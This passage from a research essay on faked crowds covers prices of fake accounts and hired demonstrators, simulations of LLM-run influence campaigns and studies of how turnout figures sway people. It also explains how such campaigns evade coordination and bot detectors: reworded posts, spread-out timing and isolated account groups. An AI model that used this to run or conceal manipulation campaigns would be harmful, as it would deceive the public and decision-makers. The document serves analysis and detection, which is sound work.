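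Engagement itself remains cheap, and €10 could buy 156,000 views on X. In a separate test with adverts, €121 bought 17,442 comments, or about 0.7 cents each, and another €130 bought 206,234 views and 200 likes. The report gives the same total, €252, for the advert test and the main purchase, so the cost of the main purchase is unclear. Ready-made accounts on X sold for about 1.3 euro cents each, well below the average price of a verification code. Sellers may be using their cheapest numbers or clearing out old accounts, so phone verification sets a weaker floor on account prices than the Cambridge averages suggest.

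### The cost of giving accounts something to say

StratCom also built a system that ran invented characters without human help after setup. ChatGPT wrote the posts, other software made matching pictures and videos, and a scheduling service published them on every platform in the test. For €10, an operator could generate thousands of images or hundreds of videos. According to the election-monitoring network EPDE (2026), a later StratCom report treats amplification by customised language-model systems as the main concern about manipulated online conversations.

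Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues did not price the text, but assumed figures give a rough estimate of its cost. Suppose each of 10,000 personas writes 20 posts a day of 50 words each, and the model reads 1,000 words of conversation before each post. The model would write 10 million words a day and read 200 million. At an assumed price of $1 per million words read or written, the text would cost $210 a day, or about two cents per persona. With a model ten times as expensive, one day of text would cost twice as much as verifying the accounts on X.

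An operator may also need fewer than 10,000 accounts. Cyabra, a company that analysed fake accounts for the StratCom report, found that newer fake accounts comment under posts by journalists and influencers instead of mainly boosting one another. A few hundred comments under posts that officers already read could have more effect than thousands of posts on pages with few readers.

### Prices of hired demonstrators

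Moldovan court records contain unusually detailed prices. On 13 November 2025 Judecătoria Chișinău (2025), a court in the capital, convicted the head of a district branch of the Șor party, which the fugitive businessman Ilan Șor led and financed. The defendant had admitted the facts. Between July and October 2022 the branch spent 8,071,678 lei on 13,379 attendances at nine protests in Chișinău. That is about 603 lei per attendance, or $32 at roughly 19 lei to the dollar. The money covered return transport, plus food at the first two protests and pay at the other seven. At that rate, a one-day crowd of 10,000 would cost about $320,000.

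Protesters who already lived in the capital seem to have been paid less. In a second case, which Judecătoria Chișinău (2025) heard in December, prosecutors alleged a standard payment of 400 lei (about $21) a day. The defendant, deputy head of one of the party's branches in the capital, denied the charge. The blog Evidence of Absence reports 400 to 600 lei per event, based on paid protesters' check-in records that include August 2024. A blog is weaker evidence than a court file, but the price does not seem to have changed much in two years.

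In Serbia, a reporter for the news channel N1 posed as a recruit for a camp of government supporters outside the presidency. A woman who said she was a coordinator offered him 7,500 dinars, or about €64. Index on Censorship reports rates of €50 to €80 a day, with women paid at the lower end, according to a human rights defender. If €64 was the daily rate, 10,000 people would cost about €640,000 a day. N1 also reported seeing payments to people who had come by bus to a ruling-party rally in Belgrade. Ana Brnabić, the speaker of parliament and a senior party official, denied that the party had done anything wrong and told N1 that people can't be bought for 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 dinars.

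In an older case from Ukraine, a man named Chernenko posed as a protester to join a train of recruits. He told Dawn that party organisers paid hundreds of young people $26 each for an overnight protest in Kyiv. He estimated that about 20% attended out of conviction, though they may have taken the money too. If he was right, counting them all as sincere supporters would have overestimated support fivefold.

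Advertised payments are less reliable than prices in court files. In August 2025 Șor publicly offered $3,000 a month, paid daily, to people who would protest in Chișinău, according to Reuters' *Fugitive Moldovan tycoon offers $3,000 a month to anti-government protesters* (2025). That is about $100 a day, three times what the district branch had spent per head in 2022. The higher figure might reflect greater legal risk, since Radio Moldova's *Moldova police warn citizens of paid protest scheme* reported a police warning that accepting such money could lead to criminal liability. The offer might also have been mostly publicity. UNN's *Pro-Russian scheme to bribe voters through an app exposed in Moldova* describes recruits who were promised large sums for attending rallies and never received them.

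| What the operator buys | Price each | Price for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified account on X | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Verified account on Telegram | $0.89 | $8,900 |
| Verified account on WhatsApp | $1.02 | $10,200 |
| Demonstrator in Kyiv, overnight (older case) | $26 | $260,000 |
| Demonstrator in Chișinău, one day with transport (2022) | about $32 | about $320,000 |
| Demonstrator in Belgrade, one day (offer) | about €64 | about €640,000 |

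By these figures, hiring one demonstrator for a day in Chișinău costs about 30 times as much as a verified WhatsApp account and about 320 times as much as a verified X account. The ratio for X falls to about 50 after allowing for failed verifications and five weeks of account removals. It rises again in a longer campaign, because organizers have to pay demonstrators every day, while the accounts need only text, upkeep and replacements.

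### Costs that grow with each extra supporter

Hired crowds don't seem to get cheaper per person as they grow. The Moldovan branch spent 500 lei a head on 978 people on 2 September 2022 and 616 lei a head on 3,249 people on 16 October. Each extra person needed pay and a seat on a bus. Somebody also had to check attendance, and the branch sent the party's monitoring department name lists and photographs of people boarding. These checks presumably stopped local organisers from charging for people who stayed at home, but they also created evidence for prosecutors.

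A hired crowd gets harder to keep secret as it grows. If each recruit independently has a probability q of telling a journalist or the police, the chance that all n of them stay silent is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at one in a thousand and n at 10,000, that chance is about 1 in 22,000. A government or a rich exile may be able to afford the wages but not to keep the payments secret.

For fake accounts, the main fixed costs are designing the personas, building the software and learning enough about local life to sound convincing. Spending on verification codes, replacement accounts and text grows with the number of accounts, but these items cost cents. Hiding the accounts' common origin could become disproportionately hard as their number grows, because 10,000 accounts form almost 50 million pairs, and any pair might reveal the link through a shared internet address, similar timing or a repeated phrase.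 An operator can limit the damage by dividing the accounts into small groups that never interact, but this requires more equipment and supervision.

The cheapest way to fake a convincing crowd is probably to combine hired people with fake accounts. At the Moldovan rate, 500 hired people cost about $16,000, and 10,000 X accounts claiming to have been there add $1,000, not counting the cost of writing posts and maintaining the accounts. Hiring 10,000 people instead would cost about $300,000 more. But the accounts add no people to the street and no phones to the location data, so an officer who sent someone to look would find only 500 people.

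## Simulated campaigns and tests of detection

Cheap accounts are of little use to an operator if they can't act together convincingly or if a platform finds them within hours. Researchers can't ethically test this by releasing thousands of disguised bots on a real network, so much of the evidence comes from simulations in which language models play both the campaign and its audience.

### Campaigners who know their teammates

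*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated network similar to X with 50 agents, each a language model with a persona and a memory. Ten of them campaigned for a political candidate and promoted a hashtag that was new to the other agents. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Half of these 40 agents shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them. Over 50 rounds, the agents chose when to post, comment, re-share and follow.

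The experiment compared three conditions, with three runs of each, and no human told the campaigners how to coordinate. In the first condition, they had a common goal but didn't know who else was pursuing it. In the second, their instructions named their teammates. In the third, they also proposed tactics every five rounds, and a separate agent merged the proposals into a joint plan.

| | Goal only | Named teammates | Joint planning |
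|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Possible links between campaigners that formed | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Similarity of campaigners' posts (ordinary agents: about 0.62) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what campaigners re-shared (ordinary agents: 0.11) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |

Telling the campaigners who their teammates were increased the group's cohesion about as much as joint planning did, although planning helped the hashtag more. Even when the campaigners knew only the goal, their posts were much more alike than other agents' posts. Most of that similarity probably came from their shared instructions, since they had made no agreement.

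The campaign did best among agents who already agreed with it. More than 80% of them had adopted the hashtag after seeing ten campaign posts, while opponents took longer. Ordinary agents re-shared the average campaign post 0.75 times in the first condition and 1.19 times in the third, but they didn't comment more often, and the audience didn't become more varied. A fifth of all agents worked for the campaign, a far larger share than an operator could expect in a national debate, so these rates are a poor guide to a real network.

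### Ten thousand simulated civilians

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used much larger simulations. The team includes Schroeder and Cha, who had warned of AI swarms in *Science*. Its main experiments had 10,000 simulated civilians, 1,000 campaign accounts and a hidden manager agent that guided the campaign. The team ran each population twice, once with the campaign and once without, and repeated the comparison 13 times.

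Each civilian had a score from 0 to 10 for an attitude such as trust in public institutions. One campaign tried to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects. Trust in Russia rose 0.130 points more than in the runs without a campaign, and support for eating insects rose 0.132 points more. A second campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336 points. All three effects were statistically significant, but even the largest was only about 3% of the scale. Roughly half of the civilians had some interaction with a campaign account. The software also worked in a larger run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign accounts.

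The civilians did not decide for themselves how far to change their minds. When one of them encountered a post, a language model rated the post, and a formula then moved the civilian's number by

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

where p is the post's rated persuasiveness, τ the civilian's trust in its source, u a weight for that civilian, r a discount for repetition, λ a rate for the topic, d the direction of the message and γ the rater's confidence. The researchers set λ before the run, and doubling it would double the effect of each exposure. The size of the final shift therefore depends heavily on their settings, and Olejnik and colleagues warn against reading it as an estimate of real persuasion.

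By the end of the second campaign, about 43% of the measured posts written by civilians were about public institutions, the campaign's topic. Someone browsing the network would have seen many ordinary users discussing it. But topics were not tracked in the runs without a campaign, so it is unclear how much of this discussion the campaign caused.

Results also vary by subject. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), adding 80 opposing agents to a simulated debate raised the share of opponents by 12.5% when the subject was abortion and by 33.2% when it was capitalism.

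### A simulation with a human counterpart

Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, simulated a Facebook experiment on voter turnout that had 61 million users, so their simulation, LLM-SocioPol, can be checked against results from real people. They placed about 20,000 agents with profiles from US census data in a real network of Twitter followers and ran them on three versions of GPT-4.1.

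Some agents saw no message and some saw a plain appeal to vote. Others saw the appeal plus a running count of likely voters and the names of up to six accounts they followed that planned to vote. A synthetic crowd presents an official with something similar, a large number and a few familiar names.

Across five repetitions, showing the count and names to everyone raised turnout by 5.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.2 points for the plain appeal. The Facebook experiment had also found that the social message worked and the plain one had no detectable effect, but its effects differed in size.

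| | Simulated agents | People on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the social message on turnout | 3.9 points | 0.39 points |
| Effect through contacts, relative to direct effect | 0.4 to 1 | 4.7 to 1 |

The agents responded to the message about ten times as strongly as people did, but passed a much smaller share of its effect on to others. Dividing every simulated result by ten would therefore correct the direct effect but not the ratio of indirect to direct effects. Shirani and Bayati point out that their agents saw the message for up to a month rather than on one day, had no distractions and never met face to face.

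Even the agreement on direction is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers instructed the agents to engage more with posts that accounts they followed had engaged with, which built in some of the peer influence. The Facebook study is also famous, so GPT-4.1's training data very likely included descriptions of its result.

### How analysts find coordinated accounts

Detecting a campaign usually means looking for accounts that behave too much alike. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method that later work has built on:

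1. Record what each account shares and when.
2. Compute how similar the records of each pair of accounts are.
3. Link the pairs that are improbably similar.
4. Inspect the clusters of linked accounts.

Suppose 1,000 accounts post during a night of protest, and an analyst compares three of them. The table shows how often each account shared a popular hashtag, an obscure video and a link to a football story.

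| Account | Hashtag (used by 500 accounts) | Video (used by 4) | Football link (used by 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 0 for two accounts with nothing in common and 1 for two that share the same things in the same proportions. On the raw counts, A and B score 0.95, but A and C also score 0.80, only because both used a hashtag that half the network was using.

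Rare items should therefore count for more. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, multiply each count by ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n the number that used the item. The weights here are 1.10 for the hashtag, 5.53 for the video and 2.40 for the football link. The similarity of A and B becomes

(2.20 × 1.10 + 5.53 × 5.53) / (5.95 × 5.63) ≈ 0.98

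where 5.95 and 5.63 are the lengths of the two accounts' weighted records. A and C drop to 0.25, and B and C to 0.13.

The analyst still has to decide whether a similarity of 0.98 is likely to occur by chance. Silva and colleagues compare each pair with random pairs that share items at the same rates, so that very active accounts and very popular items don't raise false alarms. If 40 out of 100,000 random pairs are at least as similar as A and B, the probability of such a match by chance is 41/100,001, or about 0.0004. The analyst links A and B and leaves C out. If A and B also posted the video within the same minute, timing would be a second reason to link them.

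The comparison with random pairs is needed to interpret a similarity score. In data from a Cuban influence operation, Silva and colleagues found two pairs of accounts that both had a similarity of about 0.74. One pair posted little, and chance would produce a match that close less than 1% of the time. The other pair was so active that chance would produce a match that close more than 90% of the time.

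The analyst then inspects the accounts to learn what kind of group they form. Pacheco and colleagues found six Twitter accounts that took turns using seven names, including ProTrumpMvmt and AntiTrumpMvmt. The accounts were posing as political fundraisers to take money from both sides, a motive that the similarity scores alone could not have revealed.

Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine operations that a platform had already exposed. They report AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen campaign account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Their best version averaged about 0.75, but it ranged from 1.00 on a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 on an Iranian one, where it tended to rank ordinary users as more suspicious than the operators. About half of the 9,822 known campaign accounts had too little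 activity for the method to score. The three accounts in the example would also go unscored, because the method requires at least ten relevant posts. It could score few accounts in a crowd where each posts only a few times in one night.

### Detectors against model-written accounts

Identical wording used to give many campaigns away, but language models can vary the wording of every post. In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects detectors that judge accounts one by one. They tested 11 detectors on records of 1,907 real Reddit users mixed with 1,000 simulated bots run by GPT-4o-mini.

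| Type of detector | Accuracy on BotSim | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| Text and profile data | 67.6% | 32.4% |
| Best using profile data | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| Best using links between accounts | 89.9% | 10.1% |

The text-only detector had reached 96% on a collection of bots from 2015. On BotSim, labelling every account human would have beaten it, because 66% of the accounts were human. Qiao and colleagues also asked language models to identify the bots from their text. GPT-4 Turbo scored 71% after seeing five examples and 39% with none.

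The 89.9% figure is probably too optimistic. Qiao and colleagues had collected the human posts beforehand, so bots could reply to humans but no human ever replied to a bot. A detector that looks at links between accounts can use this one-way pattern, which a real network wouldn't have. When they reversed some of the links to imitate human replies, performance declined at first.

Links between accounts can help expose real campaigns too. Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. According to Qiao and colleagues, Yang and Menczer found the bots through tweets that inadvertently gave them away. An operator could avoid such tweets, and the text classifiers that Yang and Menczer tried couldn't tell these accounts from human ones. But the accounts also replied to and retweeted one another, and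 a detector could have identified them by this coordination.

The most detailed test concerns Telegram, where channels broadcast to subscribers and forward one another's posts. For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels covering the wars in Gaza and Iran between March and August 2025. They then added fictional campaigns of 5 to 20 channels to the data, without posting anything on Telegram. A language model wrote each campaign's posts and hid them among ordinary news items. The researchers knew exactly which channels were fake, which is almost never known in a real operation.

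| What the detector compares | AUC in easier cases | AUC in harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 (copied posts) | 0.36–0.53 (reworded) |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 (within five minutes) | 0.42–0.54 (over six hours) |
| Shared words | 0.86–0.93 (distinctive names) | 0.74–0.80 (vague claims) |
| Meaning | 1.00 (four campaign posts a day) | 0.87–0.94 (one vague post a day) |

A fifth detector looked for shared web links. It was perfect when the campaign used them and useless when it didn't.

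Repeated meaning was the most durable trace of a campaign, because a campaign has to keep making its point even when it changes the wording. The detector converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so it can match an English post to a rewording or a Russian translation. The detector found every campaign that made its claim four times a day in each channel.

An analyst would have found the ranking nearly useless for the quietest campaigns, despite an AUC of 0.87. The campaign channels ranked above most real channels but below the real channels that most resembled one another. On average, at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. However, a quiet campaign may be less useful for faking an uprising, since a crowd has to look large within days.

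Mutual support among campaign accounts is also hard to disguise completely. In every condition of Orlando and colleagues' simulation, at least 82% of the campaigners' re-shares went to teammates. Accounts that avoided one another would leave less evidence of coordination, but they would lose the boost from seeming popular.

### Real movements that look coordinated

Protesters copy slogans, share the same videos and post at the same moment because they are reacting to the same event. Some also work from scripts, like the Indian party supporters who posted prepared tweets at an agreed hour. They were real people, but they would have set off any detector of identical text or timing. Pacheco and colleagues therefore treat coordination as a separate question from automation or bad intent. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli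 and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes coordinated campaigns from users who independently converge on a meme or hashtag.

Comparing accounts with random pairs solves only part of this problem. Silva and colleagues' method adjusts for activity and popularity but not for shared interests, so two members of the same student union may look improbably similar. Making many comparisons also produces false matches. A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs, so a cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of innocent pairs could link almost 5,000 pairs by chance.

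False alarms also outnumber correct ones when fake accounts are rare. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 accounts discussing a protest are fake. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real users, roughly the best accuracy in BotSim, would flag 90 fake accounts and 990 real ones. Only about 8% of the flagged accounts would be fake, yet a government could publish the list as proof that a genuine movement was artificial.

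Such errors may fall mainly on certain political groups. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set their meaning detector to catch 80% of the channels in one of the quiet campaigns, it wrongly flagged 16.6% of real channels. It flagged 30% of channels offering alternative views on geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. The word-based detector had a different bias, flagging five of the eight Israeli channels during the Iran–Israel war. With louder campaigns, the meaning detector wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of real channels.

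These rates may be somewhat too high. Antonakaki and Ioannidis counted every real channel as uncoordinated, but some of the state-aligned outlets that echo one another could be coordinating. Nobody outside those outlets knows whether they are, which is why the researchers had to simulate campaigns.

Even a correct finding of coordination doesn't show whether 500 accounts posting the same text belong to one operator or to 500 supporters. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest distinguishing a campaign from the people it has persuaded by looking at account histories, changes in network position and the direction of influence. A commander with orders to carry out in the morning may not have time for these checks.

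### An audience made of models

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated copy of the Telegram network, in which a language model played 100 of the real channels. They ran campaigns in it like those they had added to the real data. The meaning detector had found such campaigns perfectly among real channels, but it scored only about 0.6 in the simulation. When set to catch 80% of the campaign's channels, it also flagged more than half of the others.

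The simulated channels were too much alike. By the detector's measure, the typical one resembled the others about 40 times as strongly as its real counterpart did. They all reacted to the same news in the style of the same model, so the whole network looked like one campaign. If people increasingly use language models to write their own posts, the channels in real networks may also become more alike, making those networks harder to police.

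The copy also reacted weakly to a crisis. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the Iran–Israel war, the real channels published 10.6 times as many messages about the region's conflicts as on a typical day in the previous week. The simulated channels, which received real news reports but no instruction to respond, published 2.2 times as many. The simulation underestimated the response to a war, and it could be just as wrong about the response to a mutiny.

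Yet the same agents readily took up invented stories. When some simulated channels could see the campaign's posts, between 10 and 15 of them repeated its claims in their own words in each run, and none did so when the posts were hidden. This might show how a rumour spreads, or only that a model tends to repeat text written by another copy of itself. In IO Factory, the same model wrote the posts, played the civilians and rated how persuasive the posts were.

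Evidence from real networks is more mixed. Di Marco and colleagues reconstructed how 49,331 tweets spread during the 2019 British election and found that coordinated accounts had little influence on that spread. In state-run operations elsewhere, influence varied widely, and some campaign accounts were as well placed to spread messages as the most central users. That analysis covers who reposts a message and does not show whether the message changes anyone's mind.

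These simulations measure posts, attitudes and votes, and none includes an officer deciding whether to change sides. Researchers could write an officer's expectations and fear of punishment into an agent's instructions, but the agent would lose nothing by disobeying an order, so its choice would be poor evidence of what a frightened officer would do.

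## Experiments on how people and officials respond to numbers

Several research teams have given people a figure for how many others would take part in a march or an election, then recorded what those people did. The figure made some people more likely to take part and others less likely, and it had no effect on many.

### Hong Kong students and the size of a march

In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested whether students were more likely to join a protest when they expected others to join. They studied the 2016 march through Hong Kong, which opponents of Beijing's rule held every year on 1 July. A week before the march, they emailed every undergraduate at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They asked the students who replied whether they planned to march and what share of the other survey participants planned to. Students earned HK$10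 if their guess was within two percentage points.

About 17% of the students planned to march, including those who were unsure but leaned towards it. The day before the march, the researchers gave this figure to a random two-thirds of the students and reminded them of their own guesses. Two weeks after the march, they asked everyone whether they had gone. The final sample was 1,234 students, most of whom had guessed too low.

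| | Had guessed too low | Had guessed too high |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 873 | 361 |
| Effect of the figure on expected turnout of other students | up 4.5 points | down 9.5 points |
| Marched without seeing the figure | 3.5% (10 of 288) | 0.9% (1 of 113) |
| Marched after seeing the figure | 1.4% (8 of 585) | 7.3% (18 of 248) |

Students who learned that more of their peers planned to march than they had expected became 2.1 percentage points less likely to march, while those who learned that fewer planned to march became 6.4 points more likely. Across both groups, learning the figure shifted students' turnout by 2.7 points in the opposite direction from the change in their expectations.

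If people simply joined whatever others were joining, both changes should have gone the other way. Two common flaws in experiments also cannot explain why a higher number made students less likely to march. Students who wanted to please the researchers, or who took popularity as a sign that the cause was good, would have been more likely to report marching after hearing that it was popular.

The result rests on only 37 marchers. Of the 113 students who had guessed too high and were not shown the figure, only one marched. If three more of them had marched, the 6.4-point effect would have shrunk to about 3.7 points. The 2.1-point drop is statistically significant only at the 10% level. But Cantoni and colleagues also compared their results with 10,000 random reassignments of the students, and chance remained an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern.

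The students also reported their own attendance, and some may have been afraid to admit they had marched. To check for this kind of dishonesty, the researchers asked about sensitive opinions both directly and with a list question, in which people say how many statements they agree with but not which ones. Students were just as open about supporting independence either way. Only support for violence was higher when asked with the list, by 17 points. Since marching was legal and peaceful, most students probably answered honestly about it.

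The experiment also unintentionally resembled a test of false evidence, because the 17% figure accurately reported students' plans but greatly overstated how many would march. Only 3% did. On average, the students expected about 143,000 protesters, but 26,000 came. Some students apparently stayed home because they were counting on others to march. An exile movement that announces in advance that turnout will be huge could reduce its actual turnout in the same way.

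Cantoni and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the deterrent effect, though the evidence for each is only suggestive. A supporter who expects a large enough crowd can leave the marching to others. The students also thought a larger march was more likely to provoke a government crackdown. Finally, a student shows more commitment by joining a small march than a big one. Consistent with this, the students who turned out after learning that fewer people would come than they had expected had friends who were more strongly anti-authoritarian than the friends of marchers who had not seen the figure.

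Earlier research linked the spread of a social network in Russia and of mobile phones in Africa to higher protest turnout. People with phones also learn where to meet and how bad things are, so those findings do not isolate the effect of how many others they expect to protest.

A synthetic crowd can give people a turnout figure but not the experience of going to a march, and the two seem to affect people differently. *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that gave randomly chosen Hong Kong students an indirect incentive to attend one march. Those who went because of it were more likely to march again a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed.

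### Opposite reactions in Germany

Researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 1,464 likely protesters before two rallies of the AfD, a far-right German party, in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019. Some supported the AfD and others its left-wing opponents, who were organising counter-protests. Each person saw a turnout forecast for both the rally and the counter-protest, chosen at random from a low and a high one. The low and high forecasts were 5,000 and 10,000 people in Berlin, and 1,000 and 3,000 in Erfurt. All were real forecasts from people who knew the organisers or followed the protests.

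AfD supporters who saw the high forecast for their own rally were 6.1 percentage points less likely to say they would go, while counter-protesters who saw the high forecast for theirs were 5.8 points more likely to say so.

The forecast for the opposing side had no detectable effect on either group. This suggests that inflating the size of loyal rallies may not help a government keep opponents at home, though two German cities are weak evidence for what would happen under a dictatorship.

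Most of these results concern stated intentions. The researchers asked people to send in photographs of themselves at the protest, but few did so in Berlin and nobody did in Erfurt. In Berlin, the effects on who sent photographs were in the same direction as the effects on intentions, but they were statistically significant only among the counter-protesters.

The researchers attributed the difference to social rewards. Berlin's clubs had organised an anti-AfD procession with electronic music, and the Erfurt counter-protest included a free pop concert, whereas the AfD offered speeches. Left-wing participants knew more people who protested and had been to more protests themselves. They could also expect more approval. In a national survey, 43% of people said they would praise the Berlin counter-protesters, while 20% said they would praise the AfD's marchers and 54% said they would scorn them.

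The researchers had not registered these explanations in advance, and the two groups differed in other ways, including age. But protest experience seems to matter within the AfD group, because supporters who had never protested reacted about five times as strongly to the high forecast as those who had.

If the explanation is right, a fake crowd will mostly attract people to causes that their neighbours already respect. It is hard to say which German group an opposition under a repressive government resembles, because joining it openly may be dangerous even if people privately admire those who join, and people may not know how many others share that admiration.

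### An anonymous count and the faces of friends

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports the Facebook experiment that Shirani and Bayati imitated with simulated voters. The experiment separated two things that a synthetic crowd usually combines, a large number and familiar people. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, about 60 million users saw an appeal to vote with a button for announcing that they had voted, a running count of users who had pressed it, and pictures of up to six friends who had done so. About 611,000 users saw the same message without the pictures, and about 613,000 saw no message.

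The researchers then checked public voting records for 6.3 million users. The version with friends raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points. The count alone added 0.00 points, although it stood at over ten million in the published example. That estimate has a margin of error of roughly half a point either way, so the count may have had a small effect. But in a direct comparison, turnout was also 0.39 points higher with the friends than without them. In the simulation, no agent saw the count without also seeing names, so the simulation could not separate the two effects.

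Close friends also accounted for nearly all of the message's indirect effect on voting. The researchers identified close friends by how often they interacted with a user on Facebook. The average user had about ten, along with 139 other friends. Each close friend who received the message raised a user's chance of voting by about 0.22 percentage points, while other friends had no detectable effect. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends.

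Seeing friends' faces in the message raised the share of users who pressed the "I Voted" button by 2.08 points, about five times the effect on actual voting. Ordinary Facebook friends also influenced button-pressing. A synthetic crowd might similarly get many real people to post their support without getting them to do anything else. Genuine accounts would then join the fake ones, making the crowd harder to dismiss but no better as evidence of defection.

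Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting. Such appeals usually have less effect in a high-stakes election, when voters hear from campaigns on all sides, so the 2010 result is unlikely to have been a fluke.

### Why the signs and sizes differ

The three settings differ in what a person gains or loses when others take part. Voting in the United States carries no risk of a crackdown, so one reason to avoid a large crowd is absent. People who see that their friends have voted may also want to keep up with them. In Hong Kong, the figure described hundreds of fellow students, and most participants probably already knew whether their close friends were going. The news therefore changed how much their own attendance seemed to matter, but not whom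 they would meet there. The German counter-protesters could expect a better party if more people came.

Some of the difference in effect size comes from what the researchers measured. In Hong Kong, 17% planned to march and 3% did, which suggests that fewer than one in five of those who planned to march followed through. If intentions in Germany were equally unreliable, a change of 6 points in stated plans would mean a change of only about 1 point in attendance. This comparison is rough, since people's sincerity may vary with the protest, but it brings the German effects closer to the others.

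The Facebook effect is small partly because the message appeared on one day, and some users had already voted or logged in too late to vote. The Hong Kong students were personally reminded of their mistake. Among those who had guessed too high, the correction brought out about 6.4% of the people who would otherwise have stayed at home. By the same measure, Cantoni and colleagues put printed appeals to vote at 1% and door-to-door visits at 15.6%. The effect of a bulk campaign by fake accounts is probably closer to that of a printed appeal, while the effect of a fake persona that has talked to someone for months may be closer to that of a visit.

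Undecided people are also easier to influence. The effects in the Hong Kong experiment were larger when the researchers excluded students who had firmly said they would not march. An operator who could identify hesitant people would do better to write to them than to spread the same number everywhere, and the same applies to a few wavering officers in a garrison.

### Politicians who see a demonstration

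*Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave 2017) studied how 269 national and regional politicians in Belgium, including 12 ministers and six party leaders, responded to demonstrations. Each watched two invented television reports, about a minute long, on a demonstration for better treatment of asylum seekers. In some versions, about 500 people came, which the newsreader described as fewer than expected, and the footage showed gaps in the crowd. In others, more than 5,000 came, more than expected, and the footage included aerial shots of a packed march.

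The researchers also varied whether the marchers agreed on one demand, whether they stayed calm and whether they planned to return. After each report, the politicians rated how much the issue interested them, how much they agreed with the demonstrators and whether they would act.

The crowd's size and unity were its most persuasive features, and both affected all three kinds of rating. Calm behaviour affected agreement, and signs of persistence affected interest. Politicians' earlier views on asylum strongly affected their ratings, but Wouters and Walgrave found no evidence that those views changed the effect of the crowd. In a check, viewers considered the reports realistic. Invented footage of a large, united crowd can thus change what experienced politicians say they think, at least for a few minutes afterwards.

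In the experiment, the large crowd always exceeded expectations and the small one always fell short, so the results do not show whether the politicians responded to size or, as Lohmann's theory would predict, to surprise.

Local politicians reacted less favourably to size. Leuschner (2024), in *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, asked 1,003 of them in Flanders and Brussels to imagine a housing protest in their own municipality. The scenario described either 10 or 500 protesters, who were either chanting peacefully or included some who were squatting in an empty house and disturbing the neighbours.

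Faced with 500 protesters rather than 10, the politicians were more likely to discuss the issue within their party and less likely to ignore it. They were also more likely to want police to secure the site and arrest anyone causing a disturbance. They were not significantly more willing to listen to the protesters or meet them. Peaceful behaviour helped the protesters more than numbers did. It made politicians more willing to listen, meet the protesters and raise the issue with colleagues, and less likely to want police involved.

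The two experiments differ in what counts as a large crowd. A turnout of 500 was disappointing for a protest on national television but extraordinary for most Flemish towns. Leuschner suggests that local politicians may have found it impractical to talk with so many people. The politicians' jobs also differed. Most of Leuschner's were councillors, and only 64 were mayors, who head the local police in administrative matters. When the others called for arrests, they were mostly expressing an opinion.

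Leuschner also asked the politicians what share of the protesters they thought were their own voters, and the average guess was 29%. The larger crowd raised it by only 2.4 points, which could be due to chance, while peaceful behaviour raised it more than any other feature. Left-wing politicians, who expected relatively many of their voters among the squatters, were as willing to listen to squatters as to peaceful marchers. The politicians seem to have cared more about who was in the crowd than about its size. A commander may likewise care whether the people in the square include his own soldiers' families, which would explain why an operator might invent soldiers' wives rather than students.

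### Enlarged and reduced crowds in photographs

Wouters and Walgrave had to produce their footage by hand, but an operator can now alter a real photograph with software. In 2025 Stephan Scholz and Nils Weidmann of the University of Konstanz tested whether such changes affect how large people think a protest is. They took 814 real photographs from eight protest movements in Chile and Lebanon, used AI to enlarge the crowd in some and shrink it in others, and showed participants a mix of real and altered pictures. The fact-checker Munmun reports in *AI Used to Inflate Crowds in Awami League Rally Video* that the manipulation worked, but does not say how large the effect was.

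Photo-editing software is as useful to a government that wants a crowd to look smaller as it is to opponents who want it to look larger. But even a convincing edit could have the opposite effect from the one intended. In Hong Kong, expecting a higher turnout kept people at home, so a government that makes a crowd look smaller might bring out people who had been relying on others to march.

### From students and legislators to officers

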